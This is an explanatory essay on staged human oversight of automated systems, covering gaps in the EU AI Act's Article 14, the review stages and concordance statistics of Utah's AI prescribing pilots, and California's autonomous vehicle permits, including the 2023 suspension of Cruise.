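This list covers much of what oversight maturity requires, and it is unusual for a law to name automation bias. But people who know about the bias can still succumb to it, as the physicians with 20 hours of AI training did. Someone with a stop button and the authority to press it may also fail to notice that anything is wrong. Article 14 requires that overseers be enabled to detect problems, but it sets no minimum detection rate, no maximum number of cases per reviewer and no required test. Article 15 requires providers to declare a high-risk system's accuracy and the metrics used, but the Act does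 not require anyone to declare the accuracy of the person checking it. Deploying organisations have separate duties concerning the competence and authority of the staff they assign, but these duties also set no numerical standard.

Article 14 sets one numerical requirement. For certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. It does not specify how accurate these reviewers must be. If each missed 30% of false matches and their errors were independent, both would miss 9%. The true figure would probably be higher, because both look at the same pair of images and a false match that fools one is more likely to fool the other.

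These duties do not apply yet. The Act entered into force in August 2024, its first prohibitions applied from 2 February 2025, and rules for general-purpose AI models followed on 2 August 2025. The requirements for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as employment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

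The researchers in The Parliament Magazine argued that the Act should require tests of human oversight. They accepted that oversight sometimes works, citing child welfare experts in the UK who corrected wrong advice from an algorithm, but pointed to failures in policing, medicine and sentencing. The pass mark could vary by use, since a missed error in a loan decision and one in a cancer scan do different amounts of harm. The requirement could oblige each institution to choose a minimum hit rate before the test, explain how many errors would then get through, and publish the result.

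## Utah's pilots of AI prescribing

Utah has been testing staged delegation in medicine since January 2026, when an AI system run by the company Doctronic began processing prescription renewals for people with chronic conditions. Normally a licensed clinician must authorise every renewal. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can temporarily waive a state rule for one company if the agency responsible for it agrees. The office and the state's Division of Professional Licensing made such an agreement with Doctronic. They later approved pilots by other companies, including one whose software writes new prescriptions for acne.

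### A renewal from start to finish

Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes the procedure. The parties signed it in October 2025, although its title still calls it a draft. A patient opens a free account, proves their identity through an outside verification service, and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old prescription label. Software reads the drug and dose and checks the name on the label against the patient's identity. If this step fails, the request ends and the patient gets an email address for technical support. If it succeeds, the system looks for newer prescriptions in Surescripts, an American network for exchanging prescription records. When it finds one with a different dose or schedule, it sends the case to a Utah-licensed physician.

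Next the program confirms with the patient how they take the medicine and for which condition, and asks whether the medicine is working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and supplements, recent illness, and any laboratory tests the treatment requires. It then compares the answers with clinical guidelines. If the answers support a renewal, the program can issue one for 30, 60 or 90 days and send it to the patient's pharmacy. It is not allowed to start a new medicine, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance.

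Complex cases, conflicting information and signs of a complication go to a physician, and patients can ask for one at any point. Pharmacists can see that an AI system generated the renewal and may refer it to a Doctronic physician if they have concerns.

Like the refund clerk, a physician who reviews a renewal depends on what the program has gathered. If a patient has started fainting and this doesn't come up in the interview, the record will look complete and the physician will have no reason to question it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) addresses part of this problem by examining whether the pilot should depend on access to the patient's existing health records. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state medical board, lists improved requirements for records and continuity of care among the changes to the pilot.

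### Three stages without pass marks

For the first 250 patients, the Doctronic agreement requires a physician to review every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, the program sends renewals itself and physicians review every one afterwards. After that, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases and an annual review of the whole system.

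The program therefore decides renewals itself after patient 250. From then on, the pharmacist is usually the only professional who sees a renewal before the patient takes the medicine, and the pharmacist did not interview the patient. The agreement sets no deadline for the later review of the next 1,000 patients. A patient could collect a 90-day supply on the day of the request, so the value of that review depends heavily on how soon it happens.

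The agreement lists "benchmarks" for each stage but sets no numeric pass mark for any of them, so physicians could overrule the AI in half of the first 250 cases without the company missing a target. The benchmarks during prior review are the share of requests the AI approves, how often its decisions match physicians' decisions, and the share of renewals that reach the pharmacy without a technical failure. The next stage adds how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician, and the last adds patient satisfaction and speed.

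The AI's approval rate is also an ambiguous measure. It can rise because the program has become better at recognising safe renewals or because it has become less careful. The agreement sets no target for it, so readers can't tell whether a rise or a fall counts as success.

The office can also end the agreement at any time and for any reason. In April 2026 it told the medical board that Doctronic had to demonstrate consistent safety before prior review could end. The office will decide when the time comes whether Doctronic has met that condition. This lets it take unexpected findings into account, but nobody outside the office can check beforehand what result would count as failure.

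Some early press coverage differed from the signed agreement. According to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine, and the AI would then renew prescriptions in that class autonomously. The agreement instead set the threshold at 250 patients in total, and required physicians to review every case for another 1,000 patients. Becker's also reported that the pilot excluded pain management drugs, but the agreement's list includes ibuprofen, celecoxib and a headache medicine containing butalbital, a sedative.

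### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the program recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommendations to renew. In the remaining 9% they wanted more information, such as laboratory results. They considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overcautious.

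For every 1,000 requests, these percentages imply the following numbers.

| | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program recommended renewal | 655 | 65 | 720 |
| Program escalated the case | 193 | 87 | 280 |
| Total | 848 | 152 | 1,000 |

Overall agreement on what to do with a request was thus about 85%, lower than the 91% in most headlines. An unnecessary escalation takes some of a physician's time and may delay the patient's medicine, but the 65 disputed renewals matter more for the next stage. Each would reach a pharmacy before a physician asked for the missing information, whereas under prior review the physician could ask first.

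Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the cases, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, although the state had started an independent review. Fierce Healthcare called the sample small, and the number of cases is unclear. An agreement rate of 91% would have a 95% confidence interval of about 84% to 95% with 100 recommendations to renew, and about 87% to 94% with 250.

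Agreement rose to 97% when a case counted as agreed if either of two physicians accepted the recommendation. Counting this way can only raise the figure, because a second opinion can only turn disagreements into agreements. The first physician disagreed in 9% of cases and both disagreed in 3%, so the second confirmed about a third of the first one's objections. If the second physician had objected to a random 9% of cases, both would have objected to fewer than 1%. The objections therefore seem to have concentrated on particular cases, which suggests that some of them reflected real problems. The second physician's view is weaker evidence if he or she already knew the first one's decision.

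An earlier status report, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, covered about three months. Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident to the state. Doctronic rated none of its disagreements with physicians worse than "minor-to-moderate" on a published risk scale. An outside team that tried to make the system misbehave found possible weaknesses, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, only anecdotal reports of advantages such as service in several languages and at any hour. It planned to measure most benefits in later stages.

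The absence of serious incidents is encouraging, but on its own it is weak evidence that the program is safe. While physicians review every renewal first, a dangerous recommendation becomes an incident only if the physician misses it too. The number of harmful renewals that physicians stopped would be a better measure for deciding whether to remove prior review.

### Why agreement is not correctness

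Concordance measures how often the program agrees with a physician, and physicians make mistakes. Suppose physicians decide 95% of cases correctly and the program agrees with them 95% of the time. If the program disagrees only where the physicians are wrong, it is right every time. If it disagrees only where they are right, it repeats all their mistakes and adds as many of its own, so it is wrong in 10% of cases. A 95% concordance rate is therefore compatible with any accuracy between 90% and 100%.

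The AI and the reviewing physicians can also agree because they rely on the same information. TechTarget reported that Doctronic's reviewers judged each renewal on what the AI had gathered, so an omission in the interview would mislead both. Automation bias can also lead physicians to agree, since they see the AI's recommendation before forming an opinion. The five-month results do not show how often the reviewers would have caught a bad renewal. Planted test cases could measure this, as could having physicians interview a sample of patients without seeing the AI's recommendation.

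The rate of agreement between the AI and clinicians also depends heavily on what is compared. The proposal attached to the Doctronic agreement cites a company study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. In the same consultations, the leading diagnosis matched in only 81%. Neither figure covers renewals, where the program must decide whether an existing treatment is still suitable. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), a paper by the company's own scientists was the only publication about its technology as of July.

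The state made a more modest comparison in its slides for the medical board, reporting that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with one another. If that holds up, the program may disagree with physicians no more often than two competent physicians disagree with each other, but its disagreements could still be more dangerous. Two physicians might differ over whether to wait for a blood test, while the program might differ from a physician because it missed a drug interaction. The state said its analysis of the disagreements found generally mild risks, which is more reassuring than the agreement rate.

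If physicians agree with each other on about 91% of renewals, a numeric gate of 95% or 98% requires the program to agree with physicians more often than another physician would. A program could reach that figure because its cases were easier or its reviewers had become less careful.

### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter recommending immediate suspension of the pilot. The board, which advises the state on licensing physicians, had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. Its members argued that each renewal requires a clinical decision about dose, side effects, drug interactions and whether the medicine still works. Without that decision, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

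Doctronic, by contrast, argued in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient, or by following a standard set of questions, and that a program could handle renewals more thoroughly. Delays can also harm patients, who may run out of medicine they need if they cannot reach a doctor. The dispute partly depends on whether the program should be compared with good practice or ordinary practice. Neither the letter nor the proposal gave an error rate for renewals by physicians, so neither side could show whether the program was safer than the care it would replace.

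A day later, the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) refused to suspend the pilot. The division and the AI office wrote that a physician was still reviewing every renewal, so the pilot was already operating safely at the standard of care. They added that several medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch, and that such letters should result from public meetings. They invited the board to review the concordance and escalation figures with them and to comment on future proposals.

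Prior review is a reasonable ground for continuing a trial, but the reply depended on reviewers catching the program's errors, and nobody had measured whether they would. The reply also left open when prior review should end. Jan Carney, president of the American College of Physicians, and Mary Tipton, head of its Utah chapter, focused on that question in a joint letter to the board. They urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independently validated evidence showed that they were safe, effective and fair.

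The board then set up a working group on AI that meets regularly with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy to discuss proposals and safeguards, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The office also removed butalbital and flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list of medicines. Prior review now ends separately for each medication group, after 250 prescriptions within that group and with the office's approval.

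The old count of 250 patients had combined medicines with very different risks. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, put the number of drugs at 192 in *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), an average of about 1.3 patients per drug. The list ranged from vitamin C to apixaban and rivaroxaban, which prevent blood clots and can cause serious bleeding. If 250 independent cases had no serious errors, the upper limit on the serious error rate would be about 1.2%, with 95% confidence. But if only 20 of the 250 patients took a blood thinner, the limit for those patients would be about 14%.

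Counting by group lowers the bound for each group to about 1.2%, or 1.7% if reviewers catch only 70% of serious errors. The office now counts prescriptions instead of patients, so one person renewing four medicines could count several times, and a mistake in that person's medical history could affect all four.

How the office defines a medication group matters too. The agreement's list puts aspirin in the same class as apixaban and rivaroxaban. If the groups follow those classes, 250 renewals, mostly of aspirin, could end prior review for all three drugs. The office could avoid this by setting a minimum number of cases for each high-risk drug. Rarely prescribed drugs might then stay under prior review for the whole pilot, which would be sensible given how little evidence there is about them.

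The agreement ran for 12 months from its signing, so it was due to end in late October 2026. Doctronic could request one extension of up to 12 months, and according to the office's FAQ, the office would have to decide on any continuation. It is unclear whether the office granted an extension. The latest confirmed stage was prior review. Physicians were still reviewing every renewal when Fierce Healthcare described the five-month results, and the FAQ mentions no move to a later stage.

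### Numeric gates for psychiatric medicines and acne

Later Utah agreements have clearer conditions. Legion Health's pilot renews psychiatric medicines, excluding benzodiazepines and antipsychotics. The Utah Department of Commerce requires clinicians to review the first 250 requests before any go to a pharmacy. The concordance rate must exceed 98%, which allows at most four disagreements. Clinicians then review the next 1,000 after they go to a pharmacy, and the rate must exceed 99%, or at most nine disagreements, before clinicians can review only a sample. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* gives the same thresholds. August AI's renewal pilot also starts with prior review.

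Nolla Health's pilot goes beyond renewals. Its app analyses photographs of a patient's face and can prescribe creams and gels to adults with mild to moderate acne. The state signed the agreement in September 2026, and the app became available in October. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) gives Nolla 12 months from the day the service opens. All parties must sign a written approval for any change to its safety plan.

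According to the office's FAQ, two independent physicians must approve every prescription in the first stage. The company can apply to move to the next stage only after reaching at least 95% concordance with no missed hard stops across hundreds of cases. A hard stop is an automatic rule that blocks a prescription or sends the case to a person, for example when the patient is pregnant, under 18 or has severe acne. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*, citing the Los Angeles Times, reported that the first stage covers 100 patients and the next 400. The state's "hundreds of cases" is hard to reconcile with 100 patients unless some patients count more than once.

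| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renewals for chronic conditions | Renewals of psychiatric medicines | New prescriptions for acne creams and gels |
| Prior review | All renewals, at first for 250 patients, now for 250 prescriptions per medication group | All of the first 250 requests | All prescriptions, by two physicians |
| Condition for ending prior review | The office's approval, with no numeric pass mark in the signed agreement | Concordance above 98% | Concordance of at least 95% and no missed hard stops |
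| Later review of every case | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Weekly reviews |
| Long-term review | 5–10% a month | Samples, and audits after incidents | At least 10% a month, and every reported adverse event or disagreement |

Doctronic's five-month results would fail Legion's gate under either way of counting agreement. They would fail a 95% gate under the count that gives 91% but pass it under the one that gives 97%, so a gate has to specify how to combine reviewers' judgments as well as a percentage. If two physicians each agreed with the program 95% of the time, independently of each other, at least one would agree in 99.75% of cases, but both would agree in only about 90%.

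A small sample makes the pass mark less reliable. If physicians agree with the program in 95 of 100 cases, the true rate could be from about 89% to 98%. With 95% agreement in 400 cases, the range narrows to about 92% to 97%. In a 100-case sample, a program whose true rate is 93% has a 29% chance of scoring at least 95, and one whose true rate is exactly 95% has a 38% chance of scoring lower than that. To be confident that the true rate was at least 95%, a state would have to require a higher score, a larger sample, or both.

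The condition on hard stops is stricter, but its strength depends on how many patients trigger one. If 100 people use the app and none is pregnant, a perfect record is no evidence that the pregnancy rule works. Even if 30 patients should have been blocked and the app missed none of them, the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as about 10%. Because these rules are fixed and don't depend on clinical judgement, the company could test them much more thoroughly with invented patients, though this would not show how often real patients answer the screening questions wrongly.

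Nolla's plan also includes a rule for demotion. After a critical system failure, data breach or severe adverse event, the company must notify the state within 24 hours and return all prescriptions to physician review. It does not have to wait for an investigation to establish the cause. The Doctronic agreement has no such automatic trigger. It lets the office demand a plan for fixing a problem or end the pilot, and leaves demotion to the office's discretion.

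### How much a monthly sample catches

Once physicians review only a sample, their chance of noticing a problem depends on how many prescriptions the program handles. Suppose the program errs in 1% of renewals and the physicians recognise every error they see. With 1,000 renewals a month, the program makes ten errors. Each has a 90% chance of being left out of a 10% sample, so the chance that all ten are left out is 0.9^10, or about 35%. The physicians therefore have about a 65% chance of seeing at least one.

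| Renewals a month | Errors at a 1% rate | Chance that a 5% sample includes an error | Chance that a 10% sample includes an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 | 10% | 19% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 40% | 65% |
| 5,000 | 50 | 92% | Over 99% |

If physicians recognise only 70% of the errors they review, the chance of catching at least one in a 10% sample of 1,000 renewals falls from 65% to 52%. On average, the sample also leaves out nine in ten errors. A mistaken renewal can run for up to 90 days, so the monthly check may come while a patient still has most of the supply left. That timing helps patients outside the sample only if physicians then search the unreviewed renewals for the same mistake.

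A single error in the sample is also hard to interpret. A program with an error rate of 0.2% would produce at least one error in a sample of 100 about 18% of the time. The state would need a rule for how many errors trigger a wider investigation, and the Doctronic agreement has none. Sampling a fixed percentage also gives the least protection when volumes are low, as they are likely to be just after prior review ends. Utah could require a minimum number of reviews each month as well as a percentage, and sample more heavily from high-risk drugs.

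Random samples are better at measuring an overall error rate than at finding rare, dangerous cases. Reports from patients and pharmacists can help find those cases, and Nolla must have a physician review every adverse event reported. But patients have to connect a new symptom with a renewal they received weeks earlier, and a pharmacist can object only to problems visible in the prescription or the pharmacy's records.

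### Liability and changes in scope

According to TechTarget, Mello recognised the pilot's safeguards in her article but raised two concerns about the period after launch. She said the contract was unclear about Doctronic's accountability if an error injured a patient. She also warned of "scope creep", in which a company significantly changes a tool after its adoption without the scrutiny the tool received at the start.

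The state says patients keep all their usual legal remedies. Each prescription carries the name of a licensed physician, and companies must have malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure themselves. Nolla may not use its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm caused by the system's outputs. These protections are substantial, and the ban on disclaimers is clearer than the wording in the original Doctronic agreement.

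However, a clause in the Doctronic agreement supports Mello's concern. The Division of Professional Licensing promised not to enforce certain professional conduct rules against a physician who is only the named prescriber, relies on the AI and has no direct contact with the patient. Such a physician could still face a lawsuit, but not state discipline for relying on the AI. This is hard to reconcile with the office's FAQ, which says that licensing standards for the responsible professionals are unchanged. An injured patient might also have to establish whether the software company or a physician who never looked at the case was at fault.

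The agreement does more to prevent Doctronic from openly expanding the AI's task. Doctronic may renew prescriptions only for the listed drugs and may not offer services outside its proposal. It would need the state's written approval to change the proposal, for example to diagnose new conditions.

Changes inside the permitted task are harder to control. Under the same proposal, the company would use clinical outcomes to train the AI and would regularly update its safety settings. An update could make the program better on average but worse with one drug. The agreement does not require the count of 250 to restart, or physicians to resume prior review, after a significant update. Utah could require the company to report each such change and repeat a fixed set of tests before using the new version.

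The company also has a financial reason to want less review. Becker's reported that Doctronic charged $4 for a renewal, which leaves little money to pay a physician to review each one. The state has said it is in no hurry to reduce overcaution and that companies gain nothing under the agreements by escalating less. But escalations take physicians' time, so a regulator should watch for a falling escalation rate after prior review ends.

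### Whether the company and the regulator are ready

Doctronic has several elements of institutional readiness. Before the pilot, it had a network of more than 100 physicians in Utah. The agreement requires a log of every decision point, so investigators should be able to reconstruct a bad renewal. Withdrawing the AI is also easier than in many other uses. The program continues treatments that another clinician began, and no renewal lasts more than 90 days, so patients could return to ordinary care over a few months. But some of them may have used the service because they could not get an appointment, and the agreement has no plan for finding them a clinician.

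It is less clear how mature Doctronic's oversight is. Its physicians receive training for the program, but the agreement doesn't limit how many cases each may review or set a minimum share of errors they must catch. An independent check of their decisions is especially valuable because they work for Doctronic, whose progress depends on their agreeing with the AI.

Utah has much of the legal power it needs to oversee the pilots. The office must audit participants, receives monthly reports and can cancel a pilot without proving a breach. But the first published results relied on the company's own reviewers, and independent evaluation began after launch. The medical board joined the process only after objecting in public, although it had the expertise to question the drug list and was due to receive performance results under the agreement. The office has since added outside evaluators and board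 members to the review of new proposals, and has approved numeric gates for later pilots.

The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that state and federal laws technically do not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that the US Food and Drug Administration had signalled that it did not plan to intervene. Utah's decision to waive its own rules therefore matters more than it would if a federal agency were also testing the system.

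In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026), Eric Bressman, an assistant professor at the University of Pennsylvania's medical school, called relying on this kind of temporary exemption a flawed regulatory playbook. He has argued for a licensing framework for AI. Utah is considering something similar. Its slides for the medical board outline a possible path from federal evaluation to a supervised "digital residency" and then continuing enforcement by the licensing division. With a common framework, the state would not have to negotiate requirements separately with each company, although it would still have to decide what counts as passing.

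Workload may become the more immediate problem. In the same presentation, the state asked the board to help evaluate about 40 new pilot proposals. Each proposal needs people who can judge its clinical risks and software, then audit the results if the pilot goes ahead. The state can recruit outside experts for the initial assessment, but companies will later apply to end prior review based on their own data. If the office cannot check those data in time, the safest response is to keep physicians reviewing every prescription until it can.

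## Driverless cars in California

California has handed over driving in stages since 2014, when its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) began issuing permits to test self-driving cars on public roads. Nobody can approve each movement of a steering wheel in advance, the way a physician in Utah can read a prescription before releasing it, so the first stage is live supervision by a safety driver who sits behind the wheel and takes over when the car makes a mistake. At later stages the driver's seat is empty, and the people who can help may be in another state.

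### What a driving level means

SAE International, an engineering standards body, publishes the six-level scale of driving automation that the car industry uses. California's rules cite the April 2021 version. That revision clarified the line between Levels 3 and 4 and added terms for remote support, according to SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021). Below Level 5, a system works only within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and hours its maker designed it for.

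| Level | Who drives | Who must be ready to take over | Where the system works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The person | The person is already driving | No sustained automation |
| 1 | The person, while the system handles either steering or speed | The person, at every moment | Within its design domain |
| 2 | The person, who watches the road while the system handles both | The person, at every moment | Within its design domain |
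| 3 | The system | A person in the driver's seat, when the system asks or plainly fails | Within its design domain |
| 4 | The system | Nobody, because the system can bring the car to a safe stop | Within its design domain |
| 5 | The system | Nobody | Wherever a person could drive |

Choi notes in *SAE Updates Its Levels of Driving Automation* that the driver remains in charge at Levels 0 to 2. Cars at any level can have crash-avoidance features, according to SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), so a Level 0 car may still brake by itself in an emergency. Level 3 is awkward for the person in the driver's seat, who is allowed to stop watching the road but has to take over at short notice, despite the loss of vigilance that earlier experiments found.

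A car's automation level describes what its maker designed it to do. California's rules cover any vehicle that can operate at Level 3 or above, or whose maker intends it to. A prototype can therefore be a Level 4 car even if its safety driver takes the wheel every mile, and so can a campus shuttle that never exceeds 25 mph. The level does not indicate how often a car crashes. A permit, by contrast, allows a named company to run particular vehicles in particular places, and the state can withdraw it.

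The level assigned to a car still matters, because a Level 2 car needs no autonomous vehicle permit. In 2025 Tesla began a Bay Area ride service with employees at the wheel, using a system it classed as Level 2, so the service did not have to meet the requirements for driverless cars. Companies could avoid those requirements by understating a vehicle's level. To prevent that, the DMV may judge the level from demonstrations, other agencies' reports and media coverage.

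### From a safety driver to paying passengers

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the latest revision of the rules, dated 28 April 2026. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* sets the conditions for testing, and its *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* sets those for public use. The table gives the main conditions for an ordinary driverless car.

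| | Testing with a safety driver | Testing without a driver | Public deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving required beforehand | Tests in controlled conditions that resemble the intended roads | 50,000 miles on public roads with a safety driver | Another 50,000 miles on public roads without a driver |
| Evidence | A description of the safety case | An updated safety case and reports of system failures, collisions and hard braking | An updated safety case and reports of collisions, hard braking and cars stuck in traffic |
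| People responsible | Trained drivers with good records | Trained remote staff | Trained remote staff |
| Passengers | The public may ride free | The public may ride free | The public may pay, with a separate permit |
| Length of permit | Two years | Two years | Until suspension, revocation or surrender |

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk. Its scope includes the software, cybersecurity, maintenance and the company's response to incidents. The DMV may ask outside experts to review it. The safety case lets the DMV examine dangers that have not yet arisen on the road, but the company selects the evidence.

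Low-speed vehicles need only 10,000 miles at each stage, while trucks over 10,000 pounds need 500,000 (Sidley, *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). California had previously barred driverless trucks of that weight. The Teamsters union sued in August over the new permits for them (CBS News, *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules*, 2026).

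The rules set no maximum number of failures or collisions. The DMV must approve deployment if the company has submitted everything required and its testing satisfies the department that the cars pose no unreasonable risk. As with Doctronic's prescription renewals, the length of the trial is set as a number, but whether the company passes is a matter of judgment.

California is stricter than Utah about changes in scope. A company with a permit needs fresh approval, and another 25,000 test miles, before it moves into new areas, uses new types of road, changes its operating hours or raises its cars' top speed by more than 15 mph. The list does not include software updates, even those that change how the car recognises pedestrians.

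A company that wants to carry passengers also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger carriers. Under its decisions of 2018 and 2020, the commission issues pilot permits for free rides and deployment permits for paid ones, with separate versions of each for cars with a driver and cars without one. The company must first hold the matching DMV permit. The 2026 revision did not change the commission's requirements, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

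### What 50,000 miles can show

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, worked out in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how far cars would have to drive to prove themselves safer than people. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If the cars had no fatal crashes at all, the rule of three gives the distance at which the 95% upper bound on their death rate falls to the human rate:

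*n* ≈ 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph covers 21.9 million miles a year, so it would take 12.5 years to drive the required distance of about 275 million miles. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

Estimating the death rate to within 20% takes much longer. The margin of error on a count of *k* deaths is roughly 1.96/√*k*, so a margin of 20% requires about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that many deaths would take 8.8 billion miles. If the cars were 20% safer than people, the fleet would need to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing it, which would take about 500 years.

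Kalra and Paddock also made the calculation for injuries and crashes, which are more frequent.

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed with no such event | Multiple of California's 50,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 5,500 |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 78 |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 32 |

A car 100 times as deadly as the average human driver would have about a 95% chance of driving 50,000 miles without killing anyone. This mileage requirement is therefore almost useless as a test of fatal risk, and weak even as a test of the risk of ordinary crashes.

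Testing for 50,000 miles with a safety driver is better at finding common problems than rare ones. If the driver has to take over because of a system failure once every 1,000 miles, the company will record about 50 failures, enough to estimate the rate to within about 28% and to see which situations cause them. If there are no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about one every 16,700 miles. The testing also shows whether the company can train its drivers, maintain its cars and send the state complete reports on time.

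These figures depend on what a company counts. California used to collect reports of every disengagement, or each time the automated system stopped driving in a test. The 2026 revision replaced them with reports of system failures that led the safety driver to take over. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that stakeholders wanted to avoid reporting routine deactivations unrelated to safety. The old figures mixed trivial events with serious ones, but the new measure gives companies more discretion over what to report. For example, a safety driver may take over because the car is edging too close to a cyclist, and the company could decide that nothing had malfunctioned.

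Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove safety by test driving before release, and called for other testing methods and for regulation that adapts as evidence arrives. Most of the evidence about rare harm can come only from deployment, so regulators have to rely on their power to send cars back to an earlier stage for much of the protection that a mileage requirement cannot provide.

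### The suspension of Cruise

California used that power in October 2023 against Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors controlled. On 10 August the utilities commission had voted 3–1 to let Cruise and its rival Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours. A week later a Cruise car carrying a passenger collided with a fire engine. The DMV opened an investigation and asked Cruise to halve its fleet in the meantime, and Cruise agreed.

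On the night of 2 October, a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco, knocking her into the path of a Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car braked but hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph before stopping on top of her. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise met the DMV the next day. According to the department's suspension order, the company showed a video that ended when the car first stopped, and did not mention that the car had moved again. The DMV wrote that it learned of the second movement from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. Cruise replied that it had shown the full video at the first meeting. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, later found that employees had tried to play the full video to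 officials, but poor internet connections had interfered. It also found that nobody had described the dragging aloud. The firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, but did not find that employees had intended to deceive them.

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and for driverless testing, with immediate effect. It found that the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. Cruise kept its permit to test with safety drivers, so the suspension returned it to the first stage. Paid rides also had to stop, because the commission's permit depended on the DMV's.

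The vehicle did not detect that a person was underneath it, and its standard response to a minor collision was wrong in this case. Every Cruise car ran the same software and could have done the same thing, so the DMV did not need statistical evidence to take them off the road. The cars had driven about five million miles without a driver by then, and a single event over that distance is weak evidence of how often such failures occur. Cruise recalled 950 cars in November to correct the software.

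The company's failure was harder to repair because a software update could not restore the department's trust. California's permit decisions rely on what manufacturers report and certify, from test miles to the causes of crashes. If a company leaves out the worst part of a collision, the department has reason to doubt its other reports, including those that supported its earlier permits. In 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash, and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. It had resumed supervised driving in parts of the Bay Area when General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis that December.

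The demotion took 22 days, during which Cruise's other cars, which had the same flaw, continued to carry passengers. Under the current rules, the California DMV can also immediately impose narrower restrictions, such as a smaller fleet, shorter hours or a person in each car. It can do so only when there is an imminent hazard, which the rules define as a substantial likelihood that someone will be severely injured, or that a severe injury will be made worse, before an investigation can finish. That definition would cover a car that drags someone it has already hit. Misrepresenting safety information remains a separate ground for immediate suspension.

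### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, which began as a Google project, received California's first permit for driverless testing in October 2018 and took almost five more years to get permission to charge for driverless rides in the state. Cruise took less than two years between the same steps. The comparison is only suggestive, since Waymo was also gaining driverless experience in Phoenix.

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, about 55% of them in California. The company compares its crashes, regardless of who was at fault, with those of human-driven passenger vehicles on surface streets in the cities where it operates. It estimates the human crash rate from police reports and adjusts it for the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

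| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The last row implies that Waymo had about three serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Allowing for chance, its true expected number is unlikely to exceed nine. The result has stayed stable as the service has grown. An earlier Waymo analysis of 56.7 million miles found 92% fewer crashes with injured pedestrians, and the latest figure is 93%.

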